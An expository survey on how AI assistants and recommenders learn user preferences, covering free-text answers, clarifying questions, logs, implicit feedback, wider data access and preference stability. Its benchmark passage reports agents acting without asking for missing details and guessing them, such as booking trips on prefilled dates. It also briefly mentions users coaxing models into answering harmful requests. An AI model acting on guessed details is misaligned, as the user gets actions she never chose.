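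### What a short reply contains

Suppose an assistant asks someone what she likes to watch, and she types: "I like slow crime dramas with a good detective, not too much blood, and snow if I can get it. No films about American gangsters." The reply has about 125 characters. At one bit per character, its text entropy is about 125 bits.

Only part of this is preference information. Someone with the same tastes could have written "murder mysteries" or put the gangsters first, so some of the bits encode her wording rather than what she wants. Some of the content is also already predictable from the population prior, since hardly anyone would ask for a bad detective.

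For a rough estimate with invented frequencies, suppose one viewer in ten wants slow crime dramas, half want little blood, one in fifty wants snow and one in five wants no American gangsters. If these wishes are independent and she means what she wrote, her reply carries 3.3 + 1 + 5.6 + 2.3 bits about her preferences, or about 12, which is a tenth of the text entropy.

If one answer in ten is wrong, it would take about 23 yes/no answers to convey twelve bits, or nearly two minutes at five seconds each. Typing a 25-word reply takes about half a minute at the average speed of 51 words a minute. In that time she could answer six yes/no questions, which would convey about 3 bits in total. The reply is therefore the better use of her time if more than about 3% of its text entropy concerns her preferences.

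Free text is especially efficient for learning rare preferences, such as hers for snow. A question about snow would yield only 0.14 bits on average, so an adaptive procedure would probably never ask it, but she can mention snow herself.

*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of answer from 153 people. Participants described the films they liked and used a search box to name five of them. The median description had 241 characters and took 67 seconds to write, and naming the films took three to four times as long. Participants then rated 40 films, and the researchers used these ratings to compare recommendations based on each kind of answer. A language model that read only the descriptions did about as well as standard methods that used the five films.

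A choice of five films from the 10,000 in the search box could hold up to about 60 bits, and 241 characters of text hold about 240. The similar results suggest that most of the extra 180 bits had nothing to do with preferences, or that the language model couldn't use them. However, the descriptions took much less time.

### What people leave out

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) found that people's descriptions of their preferences tend to be vague, and it cites evidence that conveying preferences this way can take many requests and clarifications. For example, Li and colleagues mention a reader who says she likes articles about tennis, which could mean that she follows the professional game or that she wants to improve her serve.

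A vague free-text answer leaves the assistant unsure what the person wants. If "keep it professional" could mean four equally likely things, 2 bits of uncertainty remain after the assistant reads it. Two well-chosen yes/no questions could remove that uncertainty, so it often makes sense to ask for a description first and then follow up.

Follow-up questions can also remind people of things they forgot to mention. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. But people can't report what they have never noticed about themselves. A man who doesn't realise that he abandons every film longer than two hours won't mention length in a description, and may say it doesn't matter if asked, but his viewing history would show that it does.

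What a person says she wants (her stated preferences) sometimes conflicts with what her choices indicate she wants (her revealed preferences). Sanner and colleagues cite research on people who subscribe to some podcasts and listen to others. If someone subscribes to a history podcast but listens only to comedy, her stated preference for history may accurately describe what she would like to want. An assistant choosing something for her drive home can't tell from that statement alone that she would rather hear comedy.

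### The price of being asked

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how many questions real people will answer. Paid participants read about a product and then helped a shopping website find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions about its features. The website asked the questions that came closest to splitting the likely products in half. Participants could stop at any time and took a median of four to five seconds per answer.

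In one version of the test, the website quietly replaced wrong answers with the right ones. People answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, and 77% said they stopped because they had found the product. In the other version, the website used their actual answers, including the mistakes, and the average rose to 21. Only 38% said they stopped because they had found the product, while 34% were tired of answering and 22% found the questions irrelevant. So wrong answers waste people's time as well as losing information, because they lead to worse questions.

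In a similar study with real users, *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), people answered 15 questions on average, and 71% said they would be willing to answer 10 to 20.

The number of bits in such a session depends heavily on how often people answer correctly. In the first version of the test by Zou and colleagues, 17% of answers were wrong and 10% were "not sure". Even if every question split the possibilities evenly, each answer would carry at most 0.27 bits, so 11.4 answers would carry about 3 bits. In the second version, 12% of answers were wrong, so 21 answers could carry about 8 bits. In the other study, 95% of answers were correct, so 15 answers could carry about 13 bits. By this estimate, a session of the length people accept yields between 3 and 13 bits, while the invented reply about crime dramas carried 12.

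People in both studies answered questions about a product whose description they had just read, not about their own tastes, so their mistakes came from forgetting the description or misunderstanding the question. People might make fewer mistakes about what they want, or they might say "not sure" far more often.

Asking fewer questions and showing more options moves some of the work from answering to choosing. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model this trade-off mathematically. In their model, a shopper sends a message about what she wants, the assistant shows her n products, and she picks the best. Her payoff is

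value of the chosen product − λ_c × (information in the message) − λ_s × log n

The information in the message is how much it changes the assistant's beliefs about her preferences. λ_c is the time and effort she spends per unit of this information, and λ_s is the equivalent for searching the list. Search effort is logarithmic because finding the best of n products resolves log n of uncertainty. Picking from a list of 16, for example, resolves 4 bits.

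Messages need to be much longer to be more precise. In the model, the match between a message and her true preferences ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (exact). With 15 independent features, the paper's approximation implies that a typical match of 0.7 takes about 6 bits, and raising it to 0.9 takes another 9. It may take her less effort to send a rough message and look through a list. But every feature she leaves out multiplies the number of combinations the list has to cover, so the best length grows exponentially with the number of features. For 15 features and plausible levels of effort, the paper gives a best length of 15 products, although the growth rate it states for this example implies about nine.

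This mix of describing and browsing is best when the assistant draws its suggestions at random from what it thinks she might want. If the assistant can choose how closely to follow her message, and there are many features, she does best by using only the method that takes less effort per bit of information. A shopper who can't say what she wants should just browse. For something that takes an hour to evaluate, such as a long research report, the paper recommends a careful request and a single result.

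Dong and colleagues did not test the model on people, and its measures of effort are probably too simple. Going from 16 products to 32 adds only one bit of search effort, though the shopper has 16 more descriptions to read. The measure of messaging effort includes only preference information, but a person who types the reply about crime dramas has to produce about 125 bits of text to convey 12 useful bits.

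### Agents that don't ask

AI agents often act without asking for information they need. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 phone tasks, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agents could read a log of 3,051 past events, which showed the usual restaurant but not the time or number of guests for the new booking. An agent had to ask a simulated user for those details.

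On average, each task had 0.89 details of this kind. The seven models tested asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task, and none obtained more than 44% of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but got everything right in only 48% of the tasks. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it, while others didn't notice. For example, one agent booked a round trip for the dates the app had already filled in.

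Telling agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the necessary details, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%, and a real user might tire of unnecessary requests sooner than a simulated user would. Bose and colleagues cite a separate evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to ask about preferences made their responses worse than generic ones, so asking more often doesn't help if the questions are bad or the model misuses the answers.

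Giving agents more of the log didn't solve the problem either. With the fifty most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B's score on details that the log could reveal rose from 35% to 63%, and adding the other 3,001 events didn't raise it further. Agents with more history asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they didn't get better at asking the necessary ones. Years of restaurant bookings can show where someone likes to eat, for example, but not how many people are coming tomorrow. Without any history, Qwen3.8-27B obtained 34% of the details that only the user knew, and with the full log it obtained 21%.

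## What recommender and assistant logs yield without asking

Answering questions takes a person's time, but she also reveals some of her preferences without being asked. Recommender systems log her views, skips, likes and purchases, and assistants log her requests, rephrased requests, edits and accepted drafts. This implicit feedback can accumulate for years, but each event is weak evidence, and software often extracts much less from a long log than the log contains.

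### Why one event reveals so little

People can choose only among the things they see. A shopper who buys the second of twenty kettles on a page has probably shown that she preferred it to the first. But if she never scrolled down, her purchase reveals nothing about the bottom fifteen, and the record of the sale doesn't show whether she saw them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *APeB*, built a test for shopping assistants from the logs of a video platform with its own shop, and they warn that ranking, stock and the platform itself all influence what people buy. Layout matters too. Abdou (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, cites research in which a new interface raised the click rate by as much as 66%, presumably without changing users' preferences.

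The same event can also mean different things. One person may watch a cooking video for entertainment, while another watches it for ideas because she makes food videos for a living. Someone may click on a headline out of curiosity, open the same news site every morning out of habit, or skip a film because she saw it last week. A user may accept a draft because it is good or because she is late.

A calculation with made-up rates shows how weak a click can be as evidence. Suppose half of all viewers like westerns and click on 6% of the ones they see, while the other half click on 4%. A click raises the probability that a viewer likes westerns from 50% to 60%. But most westerns get no click from either group, so showing a viewer one yields only 0.0015 bits on average. The system would have to show about 350 westerns to get as much information as one yes/no answer with a 10% chance of error.

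Edits are more informative because they show both what the assistant wrote and what the user replaced it with. A woman who changes "Dear Sir or Madam" to "Hi both" may prefer an informal tone, or she may know the two people when the assistant doesn't. If she corrects the date of a meeting, she reveals nothing about her taste in emails.

### Longer histories in recommender systems

A recommender can make up for weak events by collecting many of them. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Item Representations in User History*, measured how much this helps on one of Meta's largest recommendation services. They used normalised entropy, a measure that Facebook engineers introduced in 2014 for predicting clicks on advertisements:

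NE = (average of −log₂ p) / H

Here p is the probability the system gave to what a person did, such as liking a video or ignoring it, and H is the entropy of that action across everyone. The numerator is the system's average log loss, and H is the average log loss from always predicting the overall rate. A value of 1 therefore means the system does no better than predicting the overall rate, and 0 would mean perfect prediction.

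Histories of 26, 76, 135 and 240 events lowered normalised entropy by 0.06%, 0.10%, 0.13% and 0.17%. Wu and colleagues fitted these four points with the curve 0.0131 × L^0.468, where L is the number of events. By this formula, doubling the history multiplies the gain by about 1.38, and ten times as much history would multiply it by 2.9.

These are gains over a ranking system that already used other data about each person, so they don't measure how much 26 events would help a system that starts with nothing. Each event was also represented by 128 numbers rather than a raw log entry. Another model produced those numbers by processing the person's earlier history and compressing its own internal state, so even the shortest history contained traces of what came before it.

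The gains are tiny when measured in bits. If viewers like 5% of the videos they see (an assumed rate), H is 0.29 bits and an improvement of 0.17% is worth at most 0.0005 bits per prediction, so it would take at least 2,000 predictions to save one bit of surprise. That is still useful to a company that makes billions of predictions a day, though a single viewer would hardly notice.

Each doubling of events, up to 240, added slightly more gain than the one before, so the amount of data about a person was still limiting the system in this range. But the range is short, because the system kept only events from the last 30 days, about 235 per person on average. If the curve held for a year's events, roughly 2,900, the gain would reach about 0.55%, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

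How a system stores a history can matter as much as the history's length. An older method that condenses the history into a summary lowered normalised entropy by 0.07% on average. Keeping the events separate lowered it by 0.15% with histories of similar length. According to the fitted curve, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about five times as many events.

Recommenders also improve as they get more data about everybody. Abdou trained ten combinations of standard software and algorithms on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions from 11 public datasets. The score measured how highly the recommendations ranked items that people had chosen. The largest sample gave the best score in about three-quarters of cases, and there was no clear point at which more data stopped helping. Each person's data made up the same share of every sample, so a larger sample contained more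 about her as well as everyone else. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a better population prior from the effect of better knowledge of the individual.

### Histories that language models fail to use

Assistants built on language models seem to reach a plateau much sooner. In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B varying numbers of items from a user's history and had it answer that user's questions. The answers improved quickly with the first few items, then levelled off, with small dips at longer history lengths. Su and colleagues suggest that irrelevant or conflicting preferences about other topics dilute the useful ones.

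A very short history can make predictions worse than no history at all. Hun Park (2026), in *MoF*, reports an experiment in which a language model predicted how many stars people would give products. Without any history, it was wrong by 0.50 stars on average. One randomly chosen past review increased the error to 0.73, two brought it back to 0.52, and four reduced it to 0.43. A single one-star review could make a generous reviewer look harsh. When the model was given a summary of the person's history instead, the error was 0.33. Each test used only 50 people, though the results are averages over three such groups.

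For *BehaviorBench*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the public trading records of 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events, and asked language models which side of a bet each account would end up on. Without any history, 53% of predictions were right. GPT-5.4 reached 71% with a list of recent trades and 73% with a written profile of the account. When predicting whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, it reached 75% with the list and 69% with the profile. If the two answers were equally common and the errors symmetrical, predictions with 73% to 75% accuracy would remove between 0.16 and 0.2 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision.

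A modest amount of history made predictions of an account's final side much more accurate, but very long histories could make the models worse at estimating how much of the account's holdings were on that side. Predictions of purchases and sales kept getting more accurate up to the full record. Part of that improvement may have nothing to do with taste, because an account can only sell shares it owns, and its past trades show what it owns. An account can also belong to several people or to a trading program.

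The shopping test by Yang, Chen and colleagues contains 5,648 cases from real customers, who had an average of 187 earlier events each, including 18 orders. The model receives a search and about 14 products that the customer looked at, and has to pick the one she bought. The search is either the vague one she began with, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), or the specific one she typed later, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

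With the vague search, GPT-5.2 picked the right product 23.8% of the time without any history, 24.7% with six past records and 25.6% with sixty. With the specific search and no history, it was right 33.4% of the time. Making the search specific therefore raised accuracy about five times as much as adding sixty records of the customer's behaviour. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a specific search, because the customer typed it after looking at products and may already have found the one she wanted.

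The records did contain useful information, since a person's own history worked better than a shuffled one, and UniSAR, a model trained on the platform's logs, improved from 14.1% to 25.9% with the history. Choosing between similar products was also hard in itself. When the alternatives were random products from the whole dataset, GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time with the vague search, which suggests that a system can do well on easy tests by understanding the search without knowing much about the shopper.

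Models sometimes miss useful information because it can be in a conversation about something else. For *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 1,936 requests whose best answer depends on a fact about the user. For example, someone asks for a workout routine, and the only clue to her age is in an old conversation about another subject. Four language models read the user's side of 50 past conversations before answering each request, and a judge model checked whether the answer suited the user.

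GPT-5.4-mini's answers were suitable 47% of the time without the history and 51% with it. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most, from 43% to 57%. The models scored between 71% and 80% when given only the relevant conversations, and about 95% when given the fact itself. The full history also contained the fact, so the models were limited by their ability to find it and work out what it implied. All four models are small or mid-sized, and larger ones may do better.

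Many assistants retrieve only the conversations that most resemble the request instead of reading the whole history. On the 895 hardest cases, a standard retrieval system searched 200 conversations, and its ten best matches included a relevant one less than 1% of the time, compared with about 5% for ten picked at random. Okite and colleagues designed the test to produce this failure by choosing relevant conversations that resembled the request as little as possible and irrelevant ones that resembled it closely. Retrieval would probably work better on real histories, but a workout request has little in common with most conversations that reveal someone's age, so a search by resemblance will tend to miss them.

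Summarising a log or retrieving only parts of it can lose nearly all of the preference information it holds, so an assistant's accuracy can plateau even when the log contains more useful information.

### Feedback inside conversations

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users rate an assistant's answers with a thumbs up or down. Many more react in their next message, for example by asking for labels on a chart or rephrasing the request.

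Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled such reactions by hand in 109 conversations from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback on an earlier answer. Users rephrased their requests, pointed out mistakes or asked for something missing. Praise was rare and hard to interpret. Some of it came from users who wanted to encourage a model after persuading it to answer a harmful request.

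When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it picked out contained any. It found 69% when it read short extracts that always ended in feedback. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might miss less. But people don't always agree about what counts as feedback. "Could you add a budget?" may be a complaint that the plan should have had one, or simply the next request.

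Training on feedback had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests where users had criticised the original answer, one using the criticism and the other using the request alone. They then trained two small language models on each set. With conversations from Chatbot Arena, using the criticism raised Vicuna-7B's score on short questions from 6.53 to 6.68 out of 10, but lowered its score on longer and harder questions from 28.7 to 24.5. Mistral-7B also did worse on the harder questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that those questions already gave clear instructions, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow such instructions less closely.

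Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers have evaluated feedback. They had models revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, with and without the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 53% of the time with the criticism and 26% without it. For the cases in which only the revision made with the criticism fixed the problem, they had a stronger model judge which revision was better. It chose the right one in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. An evaluation that relies on such a judge will make feedback look much less useful than it is.

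The evidence for this is better when the mistakes are artificial. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition that limits a command to deleting inactive accounts. With feedback, Gemini fixed 96% of the errors instead of 86%, and Qwen fixed 78% instead of 43%. Human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a planted error was gone, but on the real conversations they agreed only a little more often than chance. The study tested whether feedback helps a model revise one answer, which is easier than using it to improve future answers.

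Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question, which left only 47.9%. For example, they removed feedback from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A developer improving a model for everyone has good reason to discard that remark, but an assistant that suggests recipes to this user should keep it. Some of the removed feedback was probably too vague to act on, so the share that reveals a personal preference is likely below 52%. That share could still be the most valuable part of an assistant's log, because it shows cases where the population prior was wrong.

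People also leave evidence without typing anything. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid volunteers as they read answers from language models. In 695 comparisons of two answers, models given only the text predicted the volunteer's choice about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. If each answer was equally likely to be chosen, the information gained about the choice rose from about 0.01 to 0.06 bits per comparison. The true gain may be smaller, because Chang and colleagues selected the most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices they later predicted.

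Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, largely because people have to move the mouse to scroll through long answers. For short answers, which need no scrolling, the prediction relied more on gaze. Like clicks, gaze depends on layout. Volunteers concentrated on the opening words of the answer on the right but on a slightly later part of the one on the left. An assistant that treated a long look as approval would partly be measuring where the text was on the screen.

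### A year of messages

How much an assistant could learn from conversation also depends on how much people write to it. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University (UNU), reports that by July 2025 over 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day. That is an average of about 3.6 messages per person per day, though the number varies widely between people.

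Usage has grown since then. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Six months after signing up, they send about 50% more messages a day, according to an OpenAI figure cited in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

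These figures count messages, so estimating bits per year requires an assumption about their length. At five characters per word and one bit per character, a hypothetical heavy user who types 1,000 words a day (about 20 minutes at average typing speed) produces 5,000 bits of text a day, or 1.8 million a year. An average user who sends 3.6 messages a day, assumed to be 30 words each, produces about 540 bits a day, or 200,000 a year.

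Both totals are upper bounds on what the text could reveal about the writer's preferences, and the true amount must be far lower. About a tenth of the text entropy in the invented reply about crime dramas was preference information, but that reply answered a question about taste, while most messages to an assistant ask it to do a job. "Translate this into Spanish" reveals almost nothing about what the writer likes, and text that she pastes in may be somebody else's. She also repeats requests, so the fiftieth request to make an email shorter reveals very little that the first ten didn't.

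If 1% of the text were preference information (an illustrative figure, like the others), the heavy user's log would gain 18,000 bits of it a year and the average user's 2,000. Either would be more than enough for a description of a few hundred bits. The average user could supply 300 bits in a year even if only 0.15% of her text were new information about her preferences. So the amount of text users write in a year doesn't rule out learning a short description from conversation alone.

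However, the bits might not concern the preferences we want to learn. Someone who uses an assistant only to fix spreadsheets can write to it for years without revealing what she likes to eat. A video log is equally narrow, since it covers only what she likes to watch, and it holds less information. The roughly 2,900 events a year in Meta's system would yield about 2,300 bits if each carried as much information as a film rating, which is a generous assumption for a view or a skip.

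### Email, receipts and recorded speech

An agent that can open its user's email, calendar and purchase records is less likely to miss whole areas of her life. Assuming a wearable device recorded 10,000 words of her speech a day, or about an hour of talk, it would add 18 million bits of text a year, ten times as much as the heavy user types.

The variety of these records probably matters more than their volume. Receipts cover a range of shops that no single platform can observe. Sent email shows that she writes differently to her mother than to her bank. One of the main weaknesses of purchase records is that they don't distinguish a hotel she rejected from one she never saw. An agent that shops for her could remove that weakness by logging every option it showed her.

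But the new records overlap a great deal. A dinner with a friend might appear in her calendar, three emails, a card payment and an hour of recorded talk. Together they may reveal little more about her taste in restaurants than the payment and one remark about the food. Other people also produce much of the material. Her inbox is full of advertisements for things shops want her to buy, and her work calendar shows what her manager wants her to attend.

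Wider access is most useful when it reveals a fact that changes many decisions. A series of physiotherapy appointments in a calendar might explain why a traveller wants an aisle seat, which past bookings wouldn't reveal if the injury is new. Okite and colleagues found that models answered very well once they had the relevant fact. But that fact is harder to find when an agent has access to everything, because there is far more to search through and a physiotherapy appointment bears little resemblance to a request to book a flight.

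People let others record their behaviour when they get something in return. WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models, and the volunteers in the study by Chang and colleagues turned on their webcams for pay. Polymarket's traders leave a public record by trading, under account names that do not identify them. These examples don't show how many people would let an assistant read their email or listen to them all day. People who agree may also differ from people who refuse, in which case a population prior built from the data of those who agree would fit those who refuse less well.

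One person's permission doesn't cover the other people in her records. Her correspondents haven't agreed to let her assistant study their emails, and a wearable device records whoever is in the room. California and several other US states require everyone in a private conversation to consent before anyone records it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets companies collect personal data only for a stated purpose and keep only what that purpose requires, so it is hard to justify storing everything in case it proves useful later.

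The regulation also gives extra protection to data about health, religion and political opinions. Okite and colleagues built their test around facts that include health and religion, because the right answer to an ordinary request often depends on them. Someone who asks for a breakfast that is gentle on the stomach, or for nacho toppings, may need an answer that accounts for an illness or a religious diet. An assistant could learn these facts by asking the person one question, or by searching years of private messages, which raises legal and practical difficulties.

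## How stable the preferences are

An assistant that has read years of a woman's email may know exactly what she wanted last spring, but this helps her only if she still wants it. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. More data can correct for some causes of this inconsistency but not others, so how far it limits an assistant depends on the cause.

### Why an answer changes

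Suppose a woman gives a film four stars in March and three in September. She may think it deserves three and a half, but the website accepts only whole stars. If so, the difference is noise, because her ratings vary around an opinion that stays the same. More ratings would reduce this noise. If her errors are independent, the average of nine ratings has a typical error a third as large as that of one rating, though few people would rate a film nine times.

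Her opinion may instead depend on context. Perhaps she watched the film with friends in March and alone in September. A traveller who always takes a window seat on overnight flights and an aisle seat by day is consistent, but a log that lists only her seats makes her look indecisive. If she flies equally often by day and by night, an assistant that ignores departure times will predict her seat correctly only half the time, however many bookings it has. An assistant that uses departure times could be right every time after a handful of bookings. More data helps only if it includes the circumstance that matters, and the assistant may not know which one that is.

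She may also have had no rating in mind for the film until the website prompted her for one. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, under the influence of the question and its context. If the page showed an average of 4.2 stars in March and 3.1 in September, she may have adjusted her answer to each. In that case, an assistant with more of her ratings could learn to predict how she will rate a film when she sees a given average, but it could not discover her original rating, because she had none before she saw the page.

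A person's taste may also change permanently, which is called drift. If a man becomes a vegetarian in June, ten years of steak orders make an assistant more confident that he still wants steak. The assistant needs recent data to correct this error, because more old data would reinforce it.

A single pair of ratings fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the question or the interval before repeating it. For example, noise should be as large after a day as after a year, while drift should grow with the interval.

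### Preferences that depend on the question

The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for.

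Someone who prefers the safer bet should want more money for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later contradicted them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets. These bets were imaginary, but in a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and could revise each answer twice. When they chose the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time.

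Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews this and later work, including a version run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The gamblers there chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often, but 88% of them put a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did. Knowing which bet a gambler chose therefore gave less than a hundredth of a bit of information about which one he would price higher.

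Slovic attributes the reversals to how people set a price. They start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. When people choose instead, they have no such starting point, so the odds influence them more. Consistent with this explanation, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass instead of money.

The same thing happens outside gambling. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the one that saved more lives. If one assistant asked a council member to choose between the programmes and another asked her for the missing number, they could reach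 opposite conclusions about her priorities, even if both recorded her answers correctly.

Economists tried to eliminate the reversals with larger stakes, clearer instructions and experimental markets, and mostly failed. The reversals disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to answer consistently, but these results don't show whether they discovered a preference they already had or formed one under pressure. Slovic applies the idea of construction mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. The idea is much less likely to apply to a person's usual breakfast.

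### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Even the price someone will pay for a familiar product can depend on an irrelevant number. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy it at that price. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

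Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lesser one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Within that range, almost anything can influence whether they accept a price, but their decision then becomes a precedent. Someone who agrees to pay $25 for an average wine will pay at least that for a better one.

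The researchers found a similar pattern with an experience that has no market price. They played students an unpleasant sound for 30 seconds, then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the payment they wanted for hearing it for various lengths of time. The average was about 40 cents in the first group and 60 cents in the second, although everyone had just heard the sound.

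Consistency is the usual sign of a real preference, but an assistant's own suggestions can also produce it. Suppose an assistant happens to suggest a hotel at $180 a night on a woman's first trip, and she accepts. If she then treats $180 as normal, years of bookings will show a steady preference that began with that suggestion.

Researchers dispute the size of the effect. The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List reported failing to replicate it. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the economists had misread their own data, which fitted the original finding. Maniadis's later meta-analysis of 53 studies found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. A threefold difference in the price of a keyboard is therefore probably not typical.

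### Answers without opinions

Sometimes people have hardly anything to construct a preference from. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same questions at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and attribute them partly to politeness and a wish not to seem ignorant.

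On one issue, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, Converse's figures fitted a simple model in which a minority of people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. The model predicts that agreement between two answers should not depend on how far apart they are, because a person who answers at random is as likely to repeat an answer after four years as after two. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers would have agreed less over the longer interval.

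Christopher Achen challenged this reading in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), arguing that vague questions had caused much of the inconsistency. When he corrected statistically for unreliable measurement, the underlying opinions looked far more stable. Vague questions and a lack of opinion can produce the same inconsistent answers. An assistant should ask a better question if its first was vague, but stop asking and pick something sensible if the person has no opinion.

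### The case for stable preferences

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who helped develop the idea that people construct preferences when asked, later argued that his field had taken it too far. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he proposed that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before anyone asks about them. A shopper who doesn't know how firm a pillow she wants may construct an answer in the shop, then sleep badly on a soft pillow because she already had a preference for a firmer one. On this view, an assistant can learn about a person's inherent preferences even when her answers are unreliable, provided it can observe how she feels about the result.

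The best long-term evidence comes from studies of attitudes to risk. In meta-analyses of people who answered the same questions more than once, their descriptions of their own willingness to take risks stayed fairly stable over years, while their choices between gambles in the laboratory were much less repeatable. That fits the experiments on reversals, in which gambles produced the inconsistency. The difference also suggests that an assistant managing someone's savings might learn more by asking how she feels about risk in general than by offering her a few choices between invented investments. However, her self-description could be stable partly because her self-image is stable, and she may not behave the way she describes.

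The orderly rankings in the experiment with social security numbers add little evidence that an individual's preferences are stable. If more than 95% of people prefer the keyboard to the trackball, the population prior already includes that preference. To show that a person's own tastes are stable, researchers need to use pairs on which people disagree, and then ask each person again.

### The magic barrier

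Recommender systems provide many such repeats, because people rate films differently from one another and can rate the same film again. Bellogín, Said and de Vries, in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, use repeated ratings to estimate the magic barrier, the limit that inconsistency sets on accuracy. Suppose a woman's ratings of a film scatter around 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of half a star. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 3.5, and a system that always makes it will still be off by about half a star. Over many people and films, the barrier is

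barrier = √(average of σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of one person's ratings of one film.

Bellogín and colleagues estimate the barrier from the typical difference between two ratings of the same film by the same person, which probably overstates it. If both ratings contain the same amount of independent noise, the difference contains the noise of both. A typical difference of 10 points then implies noise of about 7 points in each rating, and a system could be more accurate than the estimate seems to allow.

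The barrier is lower for some people than for others. On Moviepilot, a German website where users rate films from 0 to 100, a standard algorithm's predictions had a typical error of 23.1 points. Bellogín and colleagues split the users in half by how much each person's ratings varied within categories such as genre. When they trained and tested the algorithm on each half separately, the error was 19.3 points for the half whose ratings varied less and 28.2 for the other.

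They interpret the difference as a sign that some people are more coherent. But someone who gives nearly every film 70 or 75 is easy to predict even if she chooses between those scores at random. The overall spread of a person's ratings, which doesn't depend on categories, was almost as closely related to her personal barrier as the best measure that used categories (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.46). So the measure may mostly distinguish people who use a narrow part of the scale from people who use all of it.

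Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave the same rating every time. About half used two different scores, and 15% used three or more. The researchers then calculated the errors of three imaginary recommenders in each round of ratings. One predicted each person's average rating, which is the best any recommender could do, but it had the smallest error in some rounds and the largest in others.

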